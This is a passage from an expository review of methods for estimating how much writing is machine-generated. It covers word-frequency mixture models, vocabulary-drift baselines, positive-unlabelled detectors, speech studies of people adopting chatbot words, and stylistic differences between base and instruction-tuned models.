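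Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews at AI conferences. Their human sample was about 40,000 reviews written for the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a machine learning conference. For the machine sample, they gave a language model the papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers, and had it write its own reviews. Later studies often use machine rewrites of the human texts instead. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), for example, takes its word frequencies from computer science abstracts and a model's paraphrases of them.

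The next step is to calculate, for each word t, the share p(t) of human sentences that contain it, and the corresponding share of machine sentences. Liang and colleagues used only adjectives, which gave steadier results than other parts of speech, and excluded technical terms. The method treats the words as independent, so the probability of a sentence x is a product over the whole vocabulary:

P(x) = ∏ p(t) for the words in x × ∏ (1 − p(t)) for the words not in x

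Each sentence now has two probabilities, one from the human frequencies and one from the machine frequencies. If a share α of the sentences in a new collection comes from a model, a sentence drawn from that collection has the probability:

(1 − α) × P_human(x) + α × P_machine(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the one that maximizes the log-likelihood:

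L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P_human(xᵢ) + α × P_machine(xᵢ)]

In an invented example with a vocabulary of two adjectives, "good" appears in 10% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences, while "intricate" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences. The probability that a human sentence contains neither word is then 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The last column of the table gives the counts in a new collection of 10,000 sentences.

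| Adjectives in the sentence | Human probability | Machine probability | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.891 | 0.855 | 8,838 |
| Only "good" | 0.099 | 0.045 | 882 |
| Only "intricate" | 0.009 | 0.095 | 262 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.005 | 18 |

Purely human text would have about 90 sentences with only "intricate", and purely machine-written text would have about 950. The actual count is 262. The log-likelihood is about −4,418 if α is 0, −4,301 if α is 0.2, and −4,350 if α is 0.4. The best fit is 0.2, where all four counts match the prediction. At that value, about 190 of the 262 sentences come from the model and 72 from people, but the method can't identify which ones.

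Liang and colleagues tested the method on reviews from before ChatGPT, mixing in machine-written reviews in known proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for later ICLR reviews and less than 2.4 points for reviews from CoRL, a robotics conference. The best detector they tried on the same task classified sentences one by one and was off by 6.2 points on the ICLR reviews.

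In real reviews, the estimated share of machine-modified sentences at ICLR rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. The share rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. The pre-ChatGPT figures should be close to zero, so they roughly indicate the method's error. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

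These percentages refer to sentences that a model has substantially changed. The estimate barely moved when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, but when they had a model expand a bare outline into a full review, the method counted the result as machine-written. A reviewer who thought of every point but had a chatbot write the prose would therefore raise α.

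The machine sample is the main weakness. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated that models had affected 35% of the abstracts, and the other 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. The human sample also has to suit the genre. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that the method estimated a machine share of 13.1% for computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022, and corrects its later estimates accordingly.

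The method is now common in studies of scientific and other writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) applied it to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, and to consumer complaints, job advertisements and press releases. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) uses 6,000 abstracts of US National Science Foundation grants that started in 2021 as its human sample.

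Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, estimate α separately for each paper, using only that paper's sentences. These estimates are much less reliable for short texts. In the two-word example, only 2.8% of sentences contain "intricate", so a typical ten-sentence abstract would not contain it. A realistic vocabulary has many more useful words, but ten sentences are still very little data.

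### Separating style from topic

Researchers in a fast-moving field change their vocabulary as they change subjects. "Prompt" has become more common in papers on language technology mainly because prompting is now a research topic. Kobak and colleagues dealt with this by sorting words by hand. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) used machine paraphrases of older texts as a control.

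The first comparison used two sets of papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language technology. One had 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022, and the other had 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. The boundaries take submission deadlines into account. Final texts for the last major conference in the older set were due in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 71,993 words that occur in both sets, 13% became significantly more or less common. That figure includes changes of topic, so it does not measure the influence of language models.

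Miletić and Falk then took one passage from each of 3,000 papers from 2022 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, improve it. They used ten prompts based on those their colleagues and students said they used, such as a request to polish the text. A rewritten passage has the same subject as the original, so a word that becomes more common in the rewrites reflects the model's style. If the same word also became more common in papers after ChatGPT's release, the model is a plausible cause.

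The words that had changed most in real papers were either technical terms, such as "embedding", which declined, or general English words. Among the general words, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Almost all the words that also changed strongly in the rewrites were general ones. Without the rewrites as a control, a researcher might have attributed the decline of "embedding" to chatbots as well.

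Very common words such as "the" and "of" made up more of the text in papers after ChatGPT's release, but in the control, the model's rewrites contained fewer of them than the originals did. Something other than this kind of editing must therefore explain the change.

The experiment used only one model, and most of the passages came from introductions. Authors in late 2024 could also choose newer models with different patterns of word use. A match between the rewrites and the real papers makes model use the likely cause, but some authors may have picked up the same patterns from what they read.

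### A longer baseline and a different genre

Two years of earlier data, as in the PubMed projection, show little about how steady a trend is. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, used a much longer baseline. They collected 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published from 2000 to 2025, treated everything up to 2022 as human, and fitted each word's trend to the years 2010 to 2022. In 2025, "underscore" was about 2,600% above its trend. "Sustainable", which had a similar background frequency and a well-known rise in use, was at most 96% above its trend in any year.

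Sanger and Maurer use sets of rare and common style words to estimate that models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. These estimates are not strict lower bounds. Sanger and Maurer used trend lines to help select the words, but they calculated the percentages by subtracting the share of abstracts that contained those words in 2022, with no allowance for further growth. They note that many of the words were already becoming more common, so some of the increase may have continued that earlier trend.

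They also tried a stricter rule, which flags an abstract only if it contains at least two common and two rare marker words. The rule flagged 11.9% of abstracts from 2024 and 18.8% from 2025. Its false-positive rate, measured on pre-2023 abstracts, rose from 0.2% for those from 2000 to 1.5% for those from 2022. That rise is small compared with the jump in 2024, but it shows that human engineers had been using more of these words for years.

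The abstracts that the rule flagged did not contain clearly more em dashes than the others. Sanger and Maurer suggest that publishers may convert dashes from one form to another when preparing a text, which would hide any difference. Typesetting changes punctuation more than it changes words, so words are safer to count in published papers.

Student essays provide a test outside scientific publishing. Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, examined 56,878 answers from a free online course on the ethics of AI. They compared answers from before ChatGPT with those submitted at least a year after its release. The average answer had grown from 150 to 230 tokens, so they measured each word's frequency relative to the length of the answer. Some results were:

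| Word | Change in relative frequency |
|---|---|
| foster | 10.84 times |
| delve | 10.45 times |
| crucial | 7.61 times |
| potential | 2.66 times |
| these | 1.30 times |
| important | 0.81 times (not statistically significant) |

Leppänen and colleagues took several of these words from the PubMed study. Students answering questions about AI ethics began to favor the same words as biomedical researchers, which a change of fashion within biomedicine cannot explain. Even so, "delve" remained rare, rising from about 3 uses per million tokens before ChatGPT to about 29 after.

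### Words that rise and then fall

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, searched for affected words in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers cover computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues started from the 20,000 most common English words, merged forms such as "delve" and "delves", and tested whether the trend of each of the remaining 14,484 changed direction or speed after 2022. They found:

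- 796 words that surged, such as "underscore" and "establish"
- 199 that declined, such as "good" and "happen"
- 71 that rose and then dropped, such as "delve", which peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025

These 1,066 words are about 7% of the words Bekkerman and colleagues tested. They call the total negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in their papers, but most of those are rare strings that hardly affect how a text reads. The variety of words within papers is stronger evidence of continuity, since it showed no significant break after 2022 in any of the five fields.

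In papers from arXiv, a preprint repository, the frequency of surge words rose by 128% in abstracts and by 131% in the rest of the text between 2015 and 2025. These words are about twice as frequent in abstracts, but they were before ChatGPT too. The similar increases address an objection to the many studies that rely on abstracts, which is that authors may be especially likely to use a chatbot for that part of a paper.

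The 71 words that rose and fell are a problem for anyone who relies on a fixed list. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models and growing public awareness of machine-sounding prose. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would conclude that scientists used chatbots less in 2025 than in 2024, even though the larger sets of marker words show a steep increase. In civil engineering, Sanger and Maurer's most useful common words for 2024 included "employ" and "utilize", but "offer" and "demonstrate" replaced them for 2025. Researchers can therefore reuse the same human baseline each year as long as they update the list of words they look for.

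### When the model has trained on the baseline

Language models have probably trained on many of the abstracts and papers in these baselines. This distorts perplexity but doesn't affect the excess-vocabulary method, which doesn't use model probabilities. Training a model on abstracts from 2021 doesn't change how many of them contain "delves".

Exposure could have a small effect where researchers ask a model to rewrite old texts, as in the paraphrase control and some versions of the mixture method. The model might change a passage less if it had memorised it. The machine sample would then look too human, and the mixture method would give a larger α for the same change in word use. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing obscure texts, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

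Machine text in the baseline matters more for word counts, but it makes the excess-vocabulary estimate too low, so the estimate is still a valid lower bound. If early chatbot use had added 0.1 percentage points to the 2022 share of an otherwise steady word, the projection for 2024 would rise by 0.3 points, because the formula would include that increase and add another 0.1 points for each of the next two years.

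## Allowing for change in human writing

Writing from 2010 contains no ChatGPT output, but people in 2026 write about different subjects and use different words. Language drift is the change over time in what people write about and how, apart from any use of language models. A detector that learns human writing patterns from an old sample may misclassify newer human habits as signs of AI.

Researchers weigh this risk differently when they choose a baseline. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published from 2009 to 2018. Even the newest abstracts predate ChatGPT by almost four years, so they are very unlikely to include early machine text, but they are also about eight years old today. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of company blogs, uses as much text as possible from just before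 ChatGPT's release, so 75.5% of its 2,250 archived posts come from captures made between 2020 and 2022. These posts are closer to current marketing prose, but some may come from early GPT-3 writing tools.

Writing can drift even if no individual writer changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, notes that the conference changed its page limits, submission format and types of paper. It also warns that a shift in word use combines changes in how people write with changes in who is writing.

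### A simulation with 2010 as the cut-off date

Researchers can't easily measure how much changes in human writing since 2022 have hurt detectors, because they need recent text that is certainly human. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by pretending that language models had spread after 2010. Detectors would then have to learn from human text written in 2010 or earlier, and researchers could test them on later text known to be human.

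Ren and colleagues sampled 10,000 abstracts from arXiv for every second year from 2010 to 2020. Four current language models summarized each abstract and wrote a new one, called a mirror, from the summary. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 mirrors, and tested it on other abstracts from each year. The network judged one sentence at a time.

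One sentence-level detector correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its false-positive rate almost doubled, from 14.1% to 26.6%. Its scores on machine text stayed fairly stable over the same years. A detector that reads whole documents should make fewer errors, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

The mixture method, which uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written, had a similar problem. With a human sample from 2010, it estimated that models had written 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, although the true share in both years was close to zero.

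The effect on a prevalence estimate follows from the formula given earlier. Suppose an investigator measures the neural network's false-positive rate on 2010 text and applies it to 2020 text, and suppose the detector's sensitivity is 90%. For a collection with no machine text at all, the estimate would be:

(26.6% − 14.1%) ÷ (90% − 14.1%) = 16.5%

One likely reason for the errors is that the models that wrote the mirrors had learned from recent text. A model's rewrite of a 2010 abstract may contain phrases that became common among scientists only later. The detector would learn to associate those phrases with machines, and then flag human writing from 2020 that contains them.

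The mixture method's error grew by 12.8 percentage points in ten years, or about 1.3 points a year. At that pace, a five-year-old baseline would add about 6 points to an estimate of machine use. This is a rough guide, because drift may not be steady and some fields change faster than others. Computer science also made up a much larger share of arXiv papers in 2020 than in 2010, so part of the measured drift probably comes from the changing mix of fields. Researchers can test their own baseline the same way by training on its earliest years and measuring the false-positive rate on each later year.

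### Learning from unlabelled current text

Certified human text from this year is scarce, but machine text is easy to generate and text of unknown origin is plentiful. Ren and colleagues propose training a detector on only the last two. They use mirrors of current abstracts as known machine text, and add an unlabelled mixture of human and machine text from the same year. The detector is trained with positive-unlabelled learning, which needs labelled examples of only one class. They call the approach test-time adaptation because the detector adapts to the collection it has to classify.

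Suppose that 300 of 1,000 unlabelled sentences come from a model, although nobody knows the number. Any rule that catches all machine text must flag at least those 300. If one such rule flags 420 sentences, 120 of them are human, and a rule that flags 310 makes only 10 such mistakes. The best rule therefore flags as few unlabelled sentences as possible while still flagging all the known machine text. If A is the known machine text and U is the unlabelled mixture, the training problem is:

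minimize P(flag | U), subject to P(flag | A) = 1

If λ is the machine share of the mixture, a rule that catches all machine text flags this share of it:

P(flag | U) = λ + (1 − λ) × false-positive rate

The lowest possible value is λ, which the rule reaches only if it flags no human text. The solution therefore gives both a detector and an estimate of prevalence.

The detector cannot perfectly separate real human and machine sentences, so the algorithm alternates between estimating λ and retraining the detector. To estimate λ, it assumes that the highest-scoring unlabelled sentences all come from a model. If 20% of the known machine sentences and 6% of the unlabelled ones score above a certain level, λ is about 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The algorithm then sets aside the highest-scoring 30% of the unlabelled sentences, retrains the detector with the rest treated as human, and repeats.

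In the simulation, this method held up much better than the fixed detector:

| Training text | Human sentences from 2010 classified correctly | Human sentences from 2020 classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled human and machine text from 2010 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Machine text and an unlabelled mixture from the test year | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| The same kinds of text, plus labelled human text from 2010 | 91.1% | 85.9% |

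Adding human text from 2010 helped slightly with sentences from that year but made the results for 2020 worse.

The method assumes that some rule can tell human from machine text. Ren and colleagues express the limit on any such rule's accuracy in terms of the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, can be at most (1 + TV) ÷ 2. At a distance of 0.8, the maximum is 90%, and if human and machine writing became identical, no detector could do better than guessing.

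The known machine text must also resemble the machine text in the mixture. In the simulation it did, because the same four models produced both with the same instructions. A real collection also contains human drafts that a chatbot has edited and output from other models. If that text differs from the mirrors, the algorithm may treat much of it as human. Mirrors made by rewriting current abstracts have another problem, because those abstracts may already be machine text.

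The method also requires a large batch of text. The simulation used 2,500 unlabelled abstracts to train each year's detector and another 834 to calibrate it, with equal numbers of human and machine abstracts. A teacher with one suspicious essay has no such batch. The method is also worse than an ordinary trained detector at recognizing machine text, so some of the reduction in false positives comes from lower sensitivity.

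### How much drift affects current estimates

Ren and colleagues next trained detectors on 2020 abstracts and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors estimated a rise in machine use more than three times as large as the adaptive method did. The true figure is unknown, but Ren and colleagues think the adaptive estimate is closer because that method stayed accurate on human text in the simulation. However, the method also misses more machine text, so its estimate may be too low.

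Pangram, a commercial detector that also learns from labelled text, gave an estimate close to the adaptive one. This supports the lower figure and suggests that drift does not have to make a trained detector inaccurate. Pangram was trained on millions of texts from dozens of fields, whereas the small detectors were trained on a few thousand arXiv abstracts. Ren and colleagues conclude that a large enough, professionally trained detector can counter drift, at least up to the present. The threefold difference therefore applies mainly to small detectors and word-frequency methods, the tools most academic researchers can afford to build.

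A further experiment suggests that subject matter has changed more than style. Ren and colleagues took abstracts of artificial intelligence papers from 2020 and 2025, and kept only the 2025 sentences that their adaptive detectors rated very likely human. They had a language model propose 256 features of style, such as the use of "we", and 256 of content, such as a mention of chain-of-thought reasoning, then used each set to predict whether a sentence came from 2020 or 2025.

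The measure of success was AUC, which here is the probability that a random 2025 sentence scores higher than a random 2020 one. Guessing gives 0.5. The content features reached 0.752 and the style features only 0.549. Language models, agents and tool use came up more often in the 2025 sentences, and reinforcement learning and self-driving cars in the 2020 ones.

The comparison probably understates the change in style, because the detectors had already removed the 2025 sentences that looked least like familiar human writing. Artificial intelligence research is also an extreme case, since few fields have replaced so many of their topics in five years. Even so, the result suggests that using a baseline on the same topics as the texts under study may remove much of the error. Where that is impossible, researchers can leave technical terms out of the features they count. Differences in topic between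 older and newer texts also distort tests of whether a model was trained on a text.

### When people pick up a model's words

People who read chatbot output every day may start to use the words that are unusually common in it. No sample from before 2022 can include this effect, and in written text it looks almost the same as direct use of a model. Researchers have therefore looked for it in speech, where people usually choose their words without a chatbot's help.

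Early evidence came from conference talks. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences, tracking eight words that ChatGPT uses especially often, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". At one of the conferences, ICML, these words had become more common in both abstracts and talks by 2024. The rise in talks was smaller, but at 5.8 standard deviations from the average for groups of similarly common words, it was still far larger than chance would explain. However, some speakers may have used a chatbot to prepare their slides or scripts, so the rise doesn't prove that they had adopted the words themselves.

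Unscripted conversation is a better test. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. They looked for 34 words associated with language models and found 20 of them. The combined use of those 20 words rose by about 23%, while the use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, a change that was not statistically significant. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but use of "crucial" fell by a quarter.

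Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI caused the rise. A change in how much of the text came from each podcast could also have caused it. Lex Fridman's share of the words rose from about 21% before 2022 to 31% afterwards because his episodes became longer.

The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), which they later extended to podcasts from as recently as April 2026. They used a classifier to select 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation, or 737,083 hours. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a blend of neutral words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The later path of the blend gave the level to expect without ChatGPT. The results for "delve" were:

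| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above expected | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise in education was on the edge of statistical significance, and the rise in the general sample was weak. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false release dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before ChatGPT appeared. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels after "delve" had fallen. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a chatbot word, while newer models also used it less.

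They then tested the effect directly with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that exposure can change what people say a few minutes later, but not whether the change lasts for months.

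In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations and found that people adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as they adapt to another person. But hundreds of millions of people talk to a few similar chatbots, so even this much imitation could move a whole language in one direction.

The evidence on unaided writing is thinner. In a randomized trial described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who only asked a model for advice or information wrote essays closer to unaided essays than to generated ones. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by contrast, reports that people who had written essays with ChatGPT still favoured its vocabulary when they later wrote one without it. According to Education Week (2025), only 18 people took part in that final session, including a second group who were using ChatGPT for the first time. The participants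 also chose topics they had already written about, so they may simply have remembered phrases from their earlier essays.

Ordinary coursework cannot show whether human writing has changed, because students may have used a chatbot. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 4,820 psychology reports by British undergraduates from 2016 to 2025, in which the use of eight words linked to AI fell in 2025. The University of Warwick's account of research on student writing reports that "delve" and "intricate" rose until 2024 and then dropped sharply. Students may have been hiding their use of AI or avoiding suspicious words in their own writing, and either would produce the same counts.

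Human imitation of AI wording seems far too small to explain the changes in scientific writing. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many PubMed abstracts as expected in 2024, while "delve" was at most 44% above its expected level in podcasts. If human authors had also increased their use of "delves" by 44%, the expected level would be higher and the ratio would fall from 28 to about 19. Speech and scientific prose may change at different speeds, but the gap is so large that most of the increase must come from direct use of models.

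Estimates based on common words are more vulnerable to changes in human writing. In December 2025, 50% of PubMed abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. If human authors had come to use it in 40% of abstracts for any reason, the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. The later fall of "delve" creates the opposite error if human writers now avoid the word, as podcast speakers seem to. The old baseline would then overstate how often people use it, and a researcher would underestimate how strongly it indicates AI-generated text.

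### Commissioning new human writing

The most direct way to keep up with changes in human writing is to pay people to write something new. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with companies in the field, know of no other solution that provides verifiable human text. The newly commissioned writing would reflect new subjects and any habits people have picked up from chatbots.

Collecting new human writing can be expensive. *Frankentext* (2025) gives a cost of about $3,613 for CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 texts that people wrote with a model's help, or $2.50 each. Unaided writing would probably cost more. Even at $2.50 per text, confirming that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than 0.01% would cost about $75,000, because it takes about 30,000 human texts with no false positives to be 95% confident of that. The sample would also need replacing as human writing changes.

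A bigger difficulty is making sure the writers do the work themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of online crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. If a third of the texts in a supposedly human sample were machine-written, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 31%.

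Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, although 31 of the 44 had taken precautions. The most common precaution was a warning not to use a model, and about a third of those who took precautions had disabled copying and pasting. Such measures reduce model use but cannot prevent it, because a worker can read an answer on one screen and type it into another. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to complete the survey.

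Many researchers remove suspicious answers afterwards, which can make a detector tested on the remaining answers look more accurate than it is. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 64% named an AI-like style as a sign of it, and 57% had excluded the answers they suspected. Suppose a detector would wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 genuine essays, but the researcher has already discarded 8 of those 10 because they sounded like a chatbot. The measured false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. Unusually fast completion is a safer reason for exclusion because it doesn't depend directly on style.

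The best evidence comes from watching people write. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates write analytical essays in supervised, in-person sessions, some with AI and some without. The group without AI is the kind of sample a baseline needs. Researchers can also record keystrokes. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) describes an interface that saves a timestamped copy of the text whenever the writer starts to delete something, so researchers can see false starts and revisions. Someone retyping a finished answer would probably leave fewer of them.

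Recording people as they write reduces their privacy. *ScholaWrite* (2025) logged the keystrokes of researchers writing papers, and had to restrict access to the raw records because they could reveal the writers' identities. The research team therefore labelled the data itself instead of hiring outside experts. Writers may also refuse to be recorded, and those who agree may not be typical.

Commissioned writing differs from what people write for their own purposes, even when it is fully verified as human. A student with an hour, an assigned topic and no internet access will write differently from a journalist with an editor. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* treats such conditions as a possible source of error in detection. It sorts most of its 803 human documents by how tightly the source controls the writing, from free-form prose to standardized scientific prose. A detector's low false-positive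 rate on supervised essays is therefore weak evidence that it will do as well on company blogs.

Commissioned writing is more useful for measuring drift when an older sample exists from the same setting. A university could compare supervised exam essays from 2019 with new ones written on similar questions under the same time limit. If a detector flagged 1% of the old essays and 3% of the new ones, the exam format could not explain the rise, although a change in the student population might explain part of it. A few thousand essays from each year would be enough to detect a rise that small reliably, but a few hundred would not.

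## Whether training on human writing removes the difference in style

Language models learned to write mostly from human text, much of it older than ChatGPT. This leads to an objection to comparing them with a dated human baseline at all:

1. Models learned from human writing, including the kind of text that goes into a baseline.
2. A good model reproduces the patterns of the text it learned from.
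3. Its output therefore has the same style as the baseline, so nobody can tell the two apart by style.

The first step is correct, and Bestvater and colleagues use it to explain the em dash in chatbot output. The second step roughly describes the aim of a model's initial training, but chatbots go through further training that changes how they write.

### When the argument would hold

The limit on any detector's accuracy depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event:

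TV(H, M) = max over E of |P_human(E) − P_machine(E)|

An event here is any property a text can have, such as containing an em dash, or any combination of properties. If 10% of human essays and 40% of machine essays contain an em dash, TV is at least 0.3. It may be higher, because another property may separate the essays better.

Being flagged by a particular detector is also such a property. Its probability is the sensitivity for machine text and the false-positive rate for human text, so the difference between those two rates cannot exceed TV. The limit that Ren and colleagues place on balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) follows from this:

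balanced accuracy = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) ÷ 2 ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

The best possible detector is right 50% of the time if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0, 65% if it is 0.3, and 95% if it is 0.9.

If a model learned the exact probabilities of its training corpus and a program sampled from them without alteration, the total variation distance (TV) between its output and the corpus would be zero. Training would then have removed the difference in style, at least relative to a baseline drawn from the same corpus. Matching only the corpus's averages would not be enough. Suppose one human essay in ten contains ten em dashes and the rest contain none, while a model puts exactly one in every essay. Both average one dash per essay, but TV is 1, because a detector could flag every essay with exactly one dash without error. *Benchmark of stylistic variation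 in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accordingly treats output that is much more uniform than human writing as a failed imitation.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used a similar bound to argue that detection would become harder as models improved. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that small differences add up over many texts. Suppose a property is 10 percentage points more common in machine text than in human text. A detector that used only this property would have a balanced accuracy of 55% on a single text. Given 1,000 independent texts, all from people or all from the model, it could count how many had the property. By the inequality in the paper's proof, its chance of error would be at most exp(−1,000 × 0.1² ÷ 2), or about 0.7%. A model could therefore write so much like people that a single essay was undetectable, even though a large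 collection of its output was still easy to recognize.

*The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025) objects that the argument treats human writing as uniform. A model that perfectly matched human writers as a group would still differ from each individual writer, so a teacher with several of a student's earlier essays might notice a change. The paper also objects that total variation distance (TV) depends on which features a researcher measures. This is true when TV is calculated from a particular set of features, but the bound takes into account every property of the full text. A detector's failure with one set of features therefore doesn't show that the two sources are the same.

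### Base models and chatbots

Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then usually train it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. Only the initial training directly rewards the model for matching the probabilities of ordinary text.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared models from before and after this further training. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the output with the human author's second passage on 66 features, mostly grammatical.

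The base versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, used most features at rates close to the human ones. The instruction-tuned versions did not, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to human writers |
|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("dances around the ring, evading blows") | 5.3 times |
| "That" clauses as subjects | 2.6 times |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development") | 2.1 times |
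| Passive verbs with no stated agent | About half |

GPT-4o also used "tapestry" about 155 times as often as the human writers did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The base models were trained on similar text but did not show these patterns, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute them to instruction tuning rather than the choice of training texts.

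A simple classifier that added up the features could tell the base models' writing from people's about 75% of the time, which requires a TV of at least about 0.5 by the bound above. A more flexible classifier did better. Some of the difference came from malfunctions, such as one base model repeating the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

Commercial detectors tend to rate text from base models as human. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, gave a small Llama 3 model the first sentences of human texts and had it continue them. GPTZero and Pangram rated the base model's continuations 96.7% and 98.8% likely to be human on average, compared with 30.3% and 17.1% for the instruction-tuned version. These detectors seem to have learned to recognize the style of chatbots rather than machine text in general. Few people write with base models, so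 this matters less for estimates of ordinary chatbot use than for claims that a text must be human because a detector rated it as human.

### How small preferences become habits

Human ratings may explain part of the change in style. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a base and an instruction-tuned Llama model complete the second halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its text than in the original human-written halves.

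Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After discarding nearly half the data for inattention and similar problems, Juzek and Ward found that participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight, but training on many such choices can greatly amplify it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the overuse in Meta's models came from this process.

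Further training can also make a rare pattern dominant. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Hamilton and Mimno then searched for "Elias" in published novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developers have released that data:

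| Text | Uses of "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 |
| Novels from 2007 to 2021 | 2.7 |
| Fiction in the initial training data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in the later training data | 52.7 |

The models' typical story is therefore not an average of the stories in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno found that many of the other stories in the later training data contained copyrighted characters or adult content. They suspect that models learn to avoid such material and write safer stories instead, but they did not test this.

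The stories averaged 640 words. At its rate in published novels, "lighthouse" would appear in at most 0.4% of passages that long. A detector that checked only for this word would have a balanced accuracy of about 75% on stories from such prompts, despite the human fiction in the models' training data.

### Sampling settings

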